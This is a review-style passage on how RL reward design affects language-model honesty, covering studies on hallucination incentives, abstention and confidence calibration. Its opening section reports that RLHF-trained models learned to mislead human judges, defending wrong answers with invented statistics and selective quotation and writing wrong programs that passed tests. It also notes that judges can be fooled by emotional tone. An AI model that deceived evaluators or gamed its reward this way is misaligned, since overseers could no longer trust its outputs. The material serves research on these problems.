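In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested human judges directly. They used PPO to train Llama-2-7B to answer two-choice questions about long passages and argue for its choice, and to train a 7B coding model to write programs. They tried two reward models for the questions, one trained on human ratings of such arguments and one on general chat preferences. They rewarded the coding model for passing the two easiest tests. Paid evaluators then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes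 to judge a program.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed after training, but evaluators marked more of the wrong arguments as correct with 100% confidence. The trained model defended wrong answers with invented statistics and selective quotation, and it argued consistently for one option, whereas before training it sometimes switched sides. Its wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote. As in Zhou's control, the effect was much weaker when Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness.

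*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) found serious problems in this setup. The reward models never saw the passage that the question was about. The policy saw a shortened passage, which in about 86–88% of cases lacked the information needed to answer. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and persuasion was the main way to raise its reward. Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full passage and switched to the newer Llama 3.1, among other changes. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept Llama 3.1 but again hid the passage from the reward model and shortened it for the policy, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose.

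Wen and colleagues defended the restrictions as part of the design, since real evaluators also work with limited information. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead. They re-ran only the questions with the general reward model and didn't repeat the human evaluation. The evaluators' error rates are therefore still evidence that a policy trained this way can mislead people, but they are weak evidence of how often that happens when the reward model and the policy have the information they need.

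### The judge's probability as the reward

Zhou reduced the judge's verdict to pass or fail. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, instead used the judge's probability that the answer is correct. They wanted this reward to stay calibrated as the policy changed. Their judge is a model of about 27 billion parameters from their own company, FuturixAI. It doesn't write text, but gives a probability for each option in a fixed list. The reward is computed as follows:

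1. Show the judge the problem and the response, without the answer key, and ask whether the final answer is correct or incorrect.
2. Ask again with the two options in reverse order, and average the two probabilities of "correct" to get p.
3. Use r = σ(1.036 · ln(p / (1 − p)) − 0.556) as the reward, where σ is the logistic function.

Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted the two constants on 1,024 labelled answers from other models and then froze them. The correction lowers most of the judge's probabilities. For example, a probability of 0.8 becomes a reward of 0.71, and 0.5 becomes 0.36.

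Each run trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on 5,584 competition mathematics problems for 100 steps, and only the reward differed between runs. In one comparison, the same base model served as an ordinary LLM judge, and the reward was calculated from its next-token probabilities and corrected in the same way. The table shows the policy's accuracy on the 500 MATH500 problems, and the reward's ECE and Brier score on the 25,600 answers that the policy wrote during each run.

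| Reward | MATH500 accuracy | ECE of the reward | Brier score of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% | – | – |
| Random | 72.8% | – | – |
| Ordinary judge | 75.5% | 0.141 | 0.106 |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% | 0.074 | 0.077 |
| Answer key | 76.9% | – | – |

The calibrated judge did about as well as the answer key and showed no sign of the inflation that Zhou found. Its average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy throughout training, while the ordinary judge's was 9 to 13 points below.

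Halving the calibration error had much less effect on the policy. The 1.3-point difference between the two judges could be due to chance (p = 0.16). Agnihotri and Kapoor explain that in 57% of the groups, all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong, so a better judge could add almost nothing useful. Its advantage in the other groups was modest. When only one answer in a group was right, the calibrated judge ranked it first 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the ordinary judge.

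GRPO's baseline also cancels part of the benefit. Because the algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward, a judge that scores every answer to a problem 0.1 too low produces the same advantages as a judge without that error. Such an error raises ECE but has no effect on training. The policy learns only from the differences between answers to the same problem. (Agnihotri and Kapoor left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so the size of those differences mattered too.)

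The judge's calibration was worse on hard problems. In a separate run on 1,758 problems that the untrained policy mostly failed, the judge assigned answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but 17% were correct. The reward in this run also gave partial credit for the steps before the first error. The policy scored 74.1% on MATH500 after this training and 75.3% after training on the same problems with the answer key. This difference could again be chance.

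This run is also a useful check on Zhou's argument, because it shows that low accuracy leaves room for inflation without guaranteeing it. At 17% accuracy the gap could have grown to 0.83, but the judge marked a steady 9–10% of wrong answers as correct for all 50 steps. The judge was about fifteen times the size of the policy and the run was short, so a longer run or a smaller judge might have produced a different result.

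A well-calibrated judge can still be easy to fool. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested eight judges of the same general type as FuturixAI's, though not FuturixAI's own, on choosing the better of two answers. When they rewrote the better answer in an emotional tone, a typical judge's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%, and good calibration didn't prevent the drop. They didn't train a policy against these judges, but a policy could learn to exploit the same weakness if tone affected its reward.

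Agnihotri and Kapoor's results come from one run per reward, with one small policy and one subject. They also cover only the judge's calibration. Like a correctness-only reward, this reward gives the policy no reason to state its own confidence accurately.

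## Paying only for correct answers: guessing replaces "I don't know"

When developers have an answer key, they don't need a judge, so a policy can't raise its reward with wrong answers that sound plausible. Developers then usually reward only correctness. But a policy that maximizes this reward should never abstain, because "I don't know" gets no more reward than a wrong answer.

### When a guess pays

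Suppose a policy would answer a question correctly with probability p. Under a correctness-only reward, answering has an expected reward of p and abstaining earns 0, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being correct, has a higher expected reward than "I don't know".

A penalty for errors changes this. If a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L, the expected reward for answering is

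p − (1 − p)L

which is positive only when p is greater than L / (1 + L). A developer who wants answers only above some threshold t should therefore set

L = t / (1 − t)

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. If the model has an 80% chance of being right, answering has an expected reward of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2, so it is better than abstaining. At 70%, the expected reward is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so abstaining is better. The penalty grows quickly with the threshold, from 1 at 50% to 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%.

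Developers can get the same threshold by giving t for an abstention and 0 for an error. If "I don't know" gets 0.75, answering has the higher expected reward only when the chance of being right is above 75%. Subtracting t from each reward and dividing by 1 − t gives the version with the penalty. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, so both versions produce the same advantages.

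### Why models produce confident falsehoods

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses this arithmetic to help explain hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models state with confidence. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. The version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), includes tests on recent models. It makes one claim about pretraining and another about scoring, and either could be true without the other.

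The pretraining claim doesn't involve rewards. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model trained to imitate text will produce errors even if the text contains none. They turn the model into a classifier that accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They then consider a test of this classifier in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors. If |V| is the number of valid statements, then

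model's error rate ≥ 2 × classifier's error rate − |V| / |E| − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of statements the classifier accepts in the training text and the share it accepts in the model's own text. Pretraining tends to make δ small.

A birthday that never appears in the training text is a simple example, with one right date and 364 wrong ones. If the model spreads its probability evenly, each date gets 1/365, which is below the cutoff of 1/364. The classifier therefore rejects every date and is wrong about the valid half of the test. The bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

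For arbitrary facts like birthdays, a pretrained model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Alan Turing used the share of items seen once to estimate how much remains unseen. Models rarely get national capitals wrong, because the training text repeats them so often. Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't remove the problem, since a model that imitates the text will express doubt where the writers did, and the writers' knowledge differed from the model's.

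Kalai and colleagues argue that later training can reduce these errors, but that developers choose between models by their benchmark scores, and most benchmarks use the same right-or-wrong scoring as a correctness-only reward. They examined ten benchmarks from prominent leaderboards and found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even WildBench may score an unhelpful "I don't know" at 3 or 4 out of 10, lower than the 5 or 6 it may give a fair answer with factual errors.

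The arithmetic behind this claim is certain, but its effect on real models is harder to establish. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose data, architectures and algorithms to raise benchmark scores, but they didn't train a model under two different scoring rules and compare how often each version abstained.

One comparison used two released OpenAI models and SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered the questions once as written and once with an instruction to make its best guess because only correct answers earn credit.

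| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On the plain questions, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini but made almost four times as many errors. GPT-5-mini became the more accurate model once it was told to guess. It then answered an additional 62% of the questions, but its accuracy rose by only 5.8 points. Only about 9% of the additional answers were therefore right, so most of its abstentions had been sensible.

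### Stating the penalty in the question

A model can't determine how cautious to be if the penalty for wrong answers is hidden. Kalai and colleagues propose an "open rubric", which states the scoring rule in the question, for example that abstaining earns 75% credit. Benchmark designers could then test whether a model changes how often it abstains when the scoring rule changes, and a model could guess in an exam without having to guess everywhere else.

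In February 2026 they tried this on SimpleQA with four models. They also tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations, in which the model writes two independent answers and abstains if they disagree. The arrows in the table show how the results change when this check is added. The net score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which corresponds to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer.

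| Model | Accuracy, question only | Net score, question only | Accuracy, told to guess | Net score, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

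On plain questions, the check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Kalai and colleagues emphasize that with open rubrics the check improved the score at every penalty, including zero. At zero penalty, however, they used a different procedure, in which the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained, so the small gains in the "told to guess" column don't come from abstention. The second column shows that a hidden penalty is enough to make the check worthwhile.

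Models responded to open rubrics, which is the stronger evidence for using them. Stating the rule raised all four ordinary net scores, with Grok 4's rising from 0.02 to 0.22. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9 points of accuracy when told to guess, so it had been withholding some answers it could get right.

But the models didn't adjust enough. Without the check, all four had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by refusing every question. A negative score means that the share of right answers among those attempted was below the threshold set by the penalty. At a penalty of 3, for example, answering was worthwhile only above 75% confidence, but each model was right on less than 75% of the questions it attempted.

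Kalai and colleagues acknowledge some objections to their proposal. Users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model that behaves well under an open rubric may not do so on ordinary questions. There, the model has to judge for itself how harmful an error would be, which is easier to test with a suitable hidden penalty. The scoring also has only three outcomes, so it can't give partial credit for "I would guess ...".

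An alternative is to let the model answer, then score how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-written questions, already reports this mismatch as calibration error. Kalai and colleagues object that a model could answer every question wrongly, state 0% confidence each time, and have no calibration error. Some users would ignore the stated confidence and believe the answers.

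### What training on solvable problems does

Training experiments provide more direct evidence. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) trained four small models with PPO: Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The training data came from DeepScaleR, a collection of about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Every problem included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. Since all the problems had solutions, that reply always earned 0.

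Song and colleagues tested the models on three sets of unanswerable questions: flawed word problems (UMWP), factual questions such as where all aliens are located (SelfAware), and flawed competition problems of their own (SUM). Abstention fell on all three sets in all four models, by more than 80% in the worst cases. On UMWP, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 30% of the questions before training and 8% after, a relative fall of 73%. Each model's average abstention rate over the three sets was 20% or less before training, so some large relative falls were small in percentage points.

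The fall is expected when only correct answers earn reward, but the training data may also have contributed. A model trained only on solvable problems may learn to expect a solution, and Song and colleagues didn't run a version with a penalty for errors.

To fix this, they replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and gave a reward of 1 for abstaining on those. They had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite DeepScaleR problems by removing a key fact, making a key fact vague, adding an impossible condition, asking about something not in the problem, or deleting the question. In one rewritten problem, consecutive whole numbers are on a blackboard, one is erased, and the rest average 35 7/17. The starting number is missing, so there are several solutions, such as 27 to 44 with 37 erased or 18 to 52 with 21 erased. A model with standard training assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered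 37, while the model trained with unanswerable problems replied "I don't know".

The arrows in the table show the change from standard training to training with 10% unanswerable problems. The last column gives the average across five sets of solvable mathematics problems.

| Model | Abstention, UMWP | Abstention, SelfAware | Abstention, SUM | Accuracy, solvable problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% | 52.8% → 50.0% |
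| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% | 53.4% → 49.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% | 49.4% → 47.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% | 33.8% → 31.8% |

The three larger models abstained far more often after training than before, but their average accuracy fell by 2 to 4 points. The largest losses, of 7 to 10 points, were on a set of only 40 competition problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B barely learned to abstain on flawed mathematics problems until the share of unanswerable problems reached 30%. One possible reason is that it almost never wrote "I don't know" at first, so there were few abstentions for training to reinforce.

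Song and colleagues conclude that the models learned to recognize the limits of their own knowledge. The reward gives only weak support for this. Let q be the probability that a problem is flawed, and p the probability that the policy solves it if it is sound. Answering then has an expected reward of (1 − q)p and abstaining has q, so abstention pays when

p < q / (1 − q)

If the policy can't tell flawed problems from sound ones, q is just the share of flawed problems in the training data. With 10% flawed problems, abstaining gives a higher expected reward when p is below 11%. With 30% the threshold is 43%, and with 50% it is 100%, so the policy should abstain on anything it isn't certain to solve. This may be why larger shares reduced accuracy more. At 50%, average accuracy fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama.

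A policy that can spot flawed problems should guess on any problem it recognizes as sound, however hard, because q is then close to zero. Training on this reward therefore teaches the policy to detect flawed problems, but gives it no reason to say "I don't know" when it can't answer a sound one.

The results on factual questions are also hard to interpret. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 99% of the unanswerable SelfAware questions, but all five sets of solvable questions were mathematics. A model that had learned to refuse every factual question would therefore have scored 100% on SelfAware without losing any accuracy in mathematics. The training data had errors too. Two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's rewrites and found that about 13% failed to meet the requirements, for example because the problem still had an answer. The model gets a reward of 0 for solving such a problem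 and 1 for giving up.

### Rewarding factual steps

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, are often trained by rewarding correct answers. In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) compared several of these models with similar ones that don't reason at length. The table shows scores on three tests, where a higher score means fewer hallucinations. TruthfulQA and the Chinese-language HalluQA measure how often a model's answers are truthful. In HaluEval-QA, the model must pick the factually correct one of two answers.

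| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.0% | 70.6% | 59.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 45.2% | 51.8% | 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7% | 38.4% | 32.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 6.9% | 11.6% | 3.1% |
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 62.6% | 53.1% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 62.4% | 70.2% | 56.0% |

Li and Ng conclude that reinforcement learning for reasoning increases hallucinations, but their figures only partly support this. The drop from DeepSeek-V3 to R1 fits their conclusion. The much larger drop to R1-Distill-Qwen-7B doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because DeepSeek made that model by supervised fine-tuning on R1's outputs. The distilled model also scored 11.6% on HaluEval-QA, far below the 50% expected from choosing randomly between two answers, so something other than missing knowledge probably contributed, such as answers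 in the wrong format. OpenAI's o1, also trained with reinforcement learning, did better than GPT-4o on all three tests.

Li and Ng give three theoretical reasons why a correctness-only reward might cause hallucinations. When right answers are rare, updates are usually zero and occasionally large, which makes training unstable. The policy must also vary its outputs to find the right answers, and some of those outputs will be false. Finally, a policy that always gives the same wrong answer never earns a reward, so it has no signal to change (in GRPO, this is a silent group). These reasons explain slow or unreliable learning, but not why a policy would give a wrong answer rather than abstain, which is explained by the guessing arithmetic.

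Their remedy, FSPO (Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization), scores the reasoning as well as the answer:

1. Split the reasoning into sentences.
2. Have a checking model compare each sentence with Wikipedia passages supplied for the question. A sentence scores 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 otherwise.
3. Add the average sentence score to the correctness reward, and compute GRPO advantages from the totals.
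4. Reverse the sign of the advantage for any contradicted sentence in a rollout with a positive advantage, and for any supported sentence in a rollout with a negative one.

If a rollout has an advantage of −0.58, a supported sentence in it gets +0.58 and becomes more likely, while a contradicted sentence keeps −0.58. Ordinary GRPO would discourage both equally.

Li and Ng used FSPO to train the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 factual questions and 8,000 mathematics problems. Its score rose from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA and from 48.0% to 83.0% on HaluEval-QA, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 35.7% to 75.5%. These gains include the effect of ordinary reinforcement learning, but FSPO beat GRPO with the correctness-only reward on HaluEval-QA and MATH-500, the two tests where Li and Ng compared them. It also beat GRPO with the sentence scores added to the reward, so reversing the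 advantages contributed to the improvement.

FSPO only partly removes the incentive to guess instead of abstaining. A plain "I don't know" gets a total reward of 0, assuming the checker finds nothing in it to support or contradict. The reward for a wrong answer ranges from −1, if the passages contradict every sentence, to +1, if they support every sentence. Abstaining therefore gets a higher reward than inventing facts, but a lower one than drawing a wrong conclusion from accurate facts.

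### Accuracy and abstention in released models

In November 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis introduced a benchmark that penalizes guessing. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. The main score is again a net score, here in percentage points, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, only four of 40 models scored above zero at launch, and Gemini 3 Pro led with 13.

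Scores are now much higher. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which dropped questions that had become too easy, Claude Fable 5.2 led in early December 2026 with a net score of 67. It answered 79% of the questions correctly, which implies that it answered about 12% incorrectly and abstained or gave a partial answer on the remaining 9%.

Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't right. For Claude Fable 5.2 this works out at 12 / 21, or more than half. Two versions of Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, had the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%. A low rate means that a model usually abstains when it would otherwise be wrong, and a model that knows very little can get one by refusing most questions. Different models also led on accuracy and hallucination rate in an earlier Artificial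 Analysis snapshot, where GPT-5.5 was the most accurate, at 57%, and Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%.

Such rankings depend on the scoring rule. With a penalty of 3 instead of 1 per wrong answer, Claude Fable 5.2's score would fall from 67 to about 43. With a penalty of 9 it would be about −29, worse than refusing every question, though the model might have abstained more if it had known the penalty.

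Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 compares Mythos 5.1 with the earlier Mythos 5 on factual questions without access to sources. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error. It would have looked like a clear improvement if judged by accuracy alone.

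Figures like these don't reveal a model's training reward, because too much else differs between models. A model may abstain less because it knows more, because its developer rewarded guessing, or because other training data made it more forthcoming. Anthropic describes the post-training of Mythos 5.1 only in general terms and doesn't give the rewards. Scores also vary with test settings. Claude Fable 5.2's net score ranged from 64 to 67 across its three highest effort settings. Some scores combine answers from two models. When Claude Fable 5's safeguards blocked a question, Artificial Analysis accepted an answer from Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, this happened on roughly 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index.

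The incentives for developers have begun to change. Kalai and colleagues found that the leaderboards they examined in mid-2025 gave almost no credit for abstaining. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now lists AA-Omniscience as one of nine tests in the Intelligence Index, so wrong answers can lower a model's place in a widely used general ranking.

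## Rising confidence during training on correctness

A model that has stopped saying "I don't know" could still signal uncertainty to users by giving its guesses a low confidence, but training only on correctness doesn't reward that either. Several groups have therefore measured how confidence changes during training.

### A training run on mathematics problems

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, with its long reasoning mode switched off, on the DeepScaleR mathematics problems. They used GRPO for about 120 steps, with eight rollouts per problem, a correctness-only reward and no KL penalty. On the AIME24 competition exam, the model's average token confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during training. The variance of its confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so by the end almost every answer had the same high confidence.

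Ma and colleagues define this confidence as the product of the probabilities of all tokens in the response. For a long solution, that product would be far below 0.98. If 1,000 tokens each have a probability of 0.99, the product is about 0.00004. The figures are presumably averages per token, which measure how predictable the solution's text is under the model's own probabilities, not the chance that the final answer is right.

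Accuracy on AIME24 rose from 27.5% to 42.5%. Ma and colleagues don't report confidence for wrong answers separately, but confidence averaged 0.98 over all answers. The wrong ones must therefore have averaged at least (0.98 − 0.425) / 0.575 = 0.965, even if every right answer had a confidence of 1.

The table shows averages over five mathematics exams, before and after training. Positive calibration error is computed like ECE but counts only the groups of answers whose confidence exceeds their accuracy. Accuracy differs between the rows because the prompt was different when the model also had to state its confidence.

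| Measure | Accuracy | ECE | Positive calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token confidence | 49.0% → 60.4% | 0.311 → 0.248 | 0.312 → 0.362 | 0.796 → 0.749 |
| Stated confidence | 46.4% → 57.4% | 0.435 → 0.372 | 0.426 → 0.363 | 0.609 → 0.532 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that training made overconfidence worse, mainly because positive calibration error rose for token confidence. This is weak evidence, because the same error fell for stated confidence and ECE fell for both measures of confidence. In the token figures, positive calibration error exceeds ECE, which is impossible by definition because positive calibration error includes only some of the terms in ECE. The reported AIME24 ECE of 0.370 is also inconsistent with an average confidence of 0.98 and an accuracy of 42.5%, which would require an ECE of at least 0.555.

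AUROC is safer evidence here because it depends only on how the answers rank by confidence. It fell for both measures of confidence, and for stated confidence it ended up little better than chance.

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, found a similar decline when they ran GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math models. They compared right and wrong responses to the same problem, measuring confidence by average log-probability per token. As accuracy rose, the right response became less likely to have the higher confidence. They left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so the decline doesn't depend on that step.

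The CAPO paper argues that GRPO pushes every pair of right and wrong responses apart with the same force, even if the right one is already well ahead. Training is therefore not guaranteed to improve their order, although this doesn't prove that it must make the order worse. CAPO instead weights each pair by σ(−d/τ), where d is the right response's lead in average log-probability and τ is a constant. With τ = 0.5, a lead of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.27 and a deficit of 0.5 gets 0.73, so training concentrates on pairs in the wrong order. CAPO also discards responses that look like lucky guesses or near misses. On AIME 2025, the 7B model's AUROC was 0.79 after CAPO and 0.54 after GRPO, with no loss of accuracy.

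Both groups trained without a KL penalty, which may have made the problem worse. In *CARE-RFT* (2026), ordinary GRPO on Qwen2.5-3B removed almost all the randomness from the model's choice of tokens, and ECE was 0.210. With a KL penalty, much more randomness remained and ECE was 0.125.

### How accuracy and calibration error can rise together

Suppose a policy faces 100 new questions with two plausible answers each. It gives its preferred answer 70% of the time and the other one 30% of the time. The preferred answer is right for 70 of the questions, and the other one is right for the remaining 30. The policy's accuracy is

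0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%

and its ECE is 0, because answers with a probability of 0.7 are right 70% of the time and answers with a probability of 0.3 are right 30% of the time.

Now suppose training makes the policy give its preferred answer 99% of the time, without changing which answer it prefers. Accuracy rises to

0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 69.6%

but nearly all answers now have a confidence of 0.99 and are right only 70% of the time, so ECE rises to 0.29. The policy has learned nothing new about any of the questions. A correctness-only reward still favors the change, because the average reward has gone up by almost 12 points.

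In an overconfident model, ECE rises during training only if confidence grows faster than accuracy. That can hardly happen if confidence starts close to 1, as it did for Llama on GSM8K in Leng and colleagues' experiments.

Pretrained models often start out calibrated in this sense. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and took the largest group's share as the confidence. In over 650 tests, pretrained models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, while post-trained ones were typically overconfident.

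Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the calibration of pretrained models to the pretraining loss, which is a proper scoring rule. If a model gave 70% of its probability to answers that were right only 60% of the time, it could reduce its loss by shifting some probability elsewhere, and pretraining tends to find such simple improvements. A reward for correctness doesn't correct this overconfidence. But they tested models from many different training recipes, so their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a correctness-only reward.

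### An answer that the reasoning has already settled

In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) studied models whose confidence was close to 1 from the start. The models answered multiple-choice questions or labelled messages as safe or unsafe. Their confidence was the probability of the token that names the chosen option.

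They fine-tuned three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, on 500 examples of each task. They trained one version of each model on the right answers with supervised fine-tuning, and another using GRPO with a reward only for correctness. The table shows accuracy and ECE, averaged over the three sizes. The last column gives the results for their remedy, a separate loss on the answer token.

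| Test set | Before training | Supervised | GRPO | GRPO with answer-token loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (same source as training) | 75.0%, 0.226 | 76.3%, 0.074 | 79.8%, 0.187 | 78.4%, 0.131 |
| OpenBookQA (new source) | 86.3%, 0.123 | 86.9%, 0.046 | 91.1%, 0.077 | 92.5%, 0.030 |
| OpenAI Moderation (same source as training) | 79.4%, 0.193 | 86.5%, 0.042 | 88.5%, 0.113 | 88.9%, 0.076 |
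| XSTest (new source) | 79.8%, 0.189 | 83.0%, 0.090 | 84.6%, 0.153 | 85.4%, 0.103 |

GRPO gave higher accuracy than supervised fine-tuning in 11 of the 12 pairings of model and test set, but supervised fine-tuning gave lower ECE, meaning better calibration, in all 12. GRPO also lowered ECE in all 12 compared with the untrained model, but this improvement seems to come almost entirely from higher accuracy. On XSTest, the smallest GRPO model had an accuracy of 79.78% and an ECE of 0.2022, which add up to exactly 1, as they would if its confidence were always about 100%.

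The comparison between the two training methods is uneven because the supervised models answered immediately, while the GRPO models reasoned first. Reasoning alone may account for much of the overconfidence. Before any training, Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 rollouts per question and measured the probability of the answer token. It was above 0.99 in 94.6% to 99.9% of rollouts, depending on the model and dataset, whether or not the answer was right.

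To find out why, they replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that had led to a different option. The model switched to the new option in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. The reasoning has almost determined the answer token by the time the model reaches it. The token's probability therefore reflects how clearly the reasoning points to an option, and is weak evidence that the reasoning is sound.

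For example, suppose 70 of 100 rollouts end in option B and 30 in option C, and each gives its answer a probability of 0.99. A user who reads one rollout sees 99% confidence, although the policy chooses B only 70% of the time. The uncertainty is in which line of reasoning the policy follows, and the probability of the answer token doesn't reflect it.

Yaldiz and colleagues argue that GRPO can't fix this because it reinforces whole rollouts, and almost none of the available rollouts have moderate confidence. Also, a correctness-only reward wouldn't favor such rollouts even if they were common, and Yaldiz and colleagues make a similar point. If the right option had a well-calibrated probability of 0.7 after the reasoning, each rewarded rollout would still push that probability higher.

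### A separate loss for the answer token

To remedy this, Yaldiz and colleagues remove the answer token from GRPO by setting its advantage to 0, and leave the other tokens' advantages unchanged. They train the answer token with a small separate loss, which pushes the chosen option's probability towards 1 if the answer is right and pushes all options towards equal probability if it is wrong. They chose equal probabilities because the answer might no longer match the reasoning if the chosen option fell below the others.

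The remedy lowered ECE in all 12 comparisons with ordinary GRPO, by as much as 0.084. Accuracy changes ranged from −2.7 to +2.5 points. ECE was lower than with supervised fine-tuning in only 3 of 12 cases.

Some overconfidence is built into the remedy. If a policy is right with probability p and can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, the loss for K options is smallest at a confidence of

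p + (1 − p) / K

With two options and p = 0.89, this is 0.945, which is 5.5 points too high.

A correction after training did better than the remedy on OpenAI Moderation. Yaldiz and colleagues applied isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve from confidence to observed accuracy, to the ordinary GRPO models. This lowered ECE to between 0.041 and 0.049, compared with 0.071 to 0.087 for the remedy alone. Combining the two gave 0.028 to 0.038. Yaldiz and colleagues don't report AUROC, so it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from distinguishing right answers from wrong ones and how much from lowering confidence in general.

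### Reasoning models that state their confidence better

Other researchers have found that reasoning models are better calibrated. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families, all with about 32 billion parameters. Each model stated its confidence by choosing one of ten ranges. The reasoning models had better ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of 36 comparisons. (Two of the six, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, have identical figures in the published tables, so one set is probably a copying mistake.)

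On TriviaQA, for example, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.042 and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had 0.129, with almost the same accuracy. The better calibration seems to come from the reasoning itself. When Yoon and colleagues cut the backtracking and alternative ideas out of the R1-Distill model's reasoning, its ECE rose to 0.161. The ECE of GLM-4-32B, a non-reasoning model, fell from 0.150 to 0.029 without any training when they showed it three examples of reasoning with these features.

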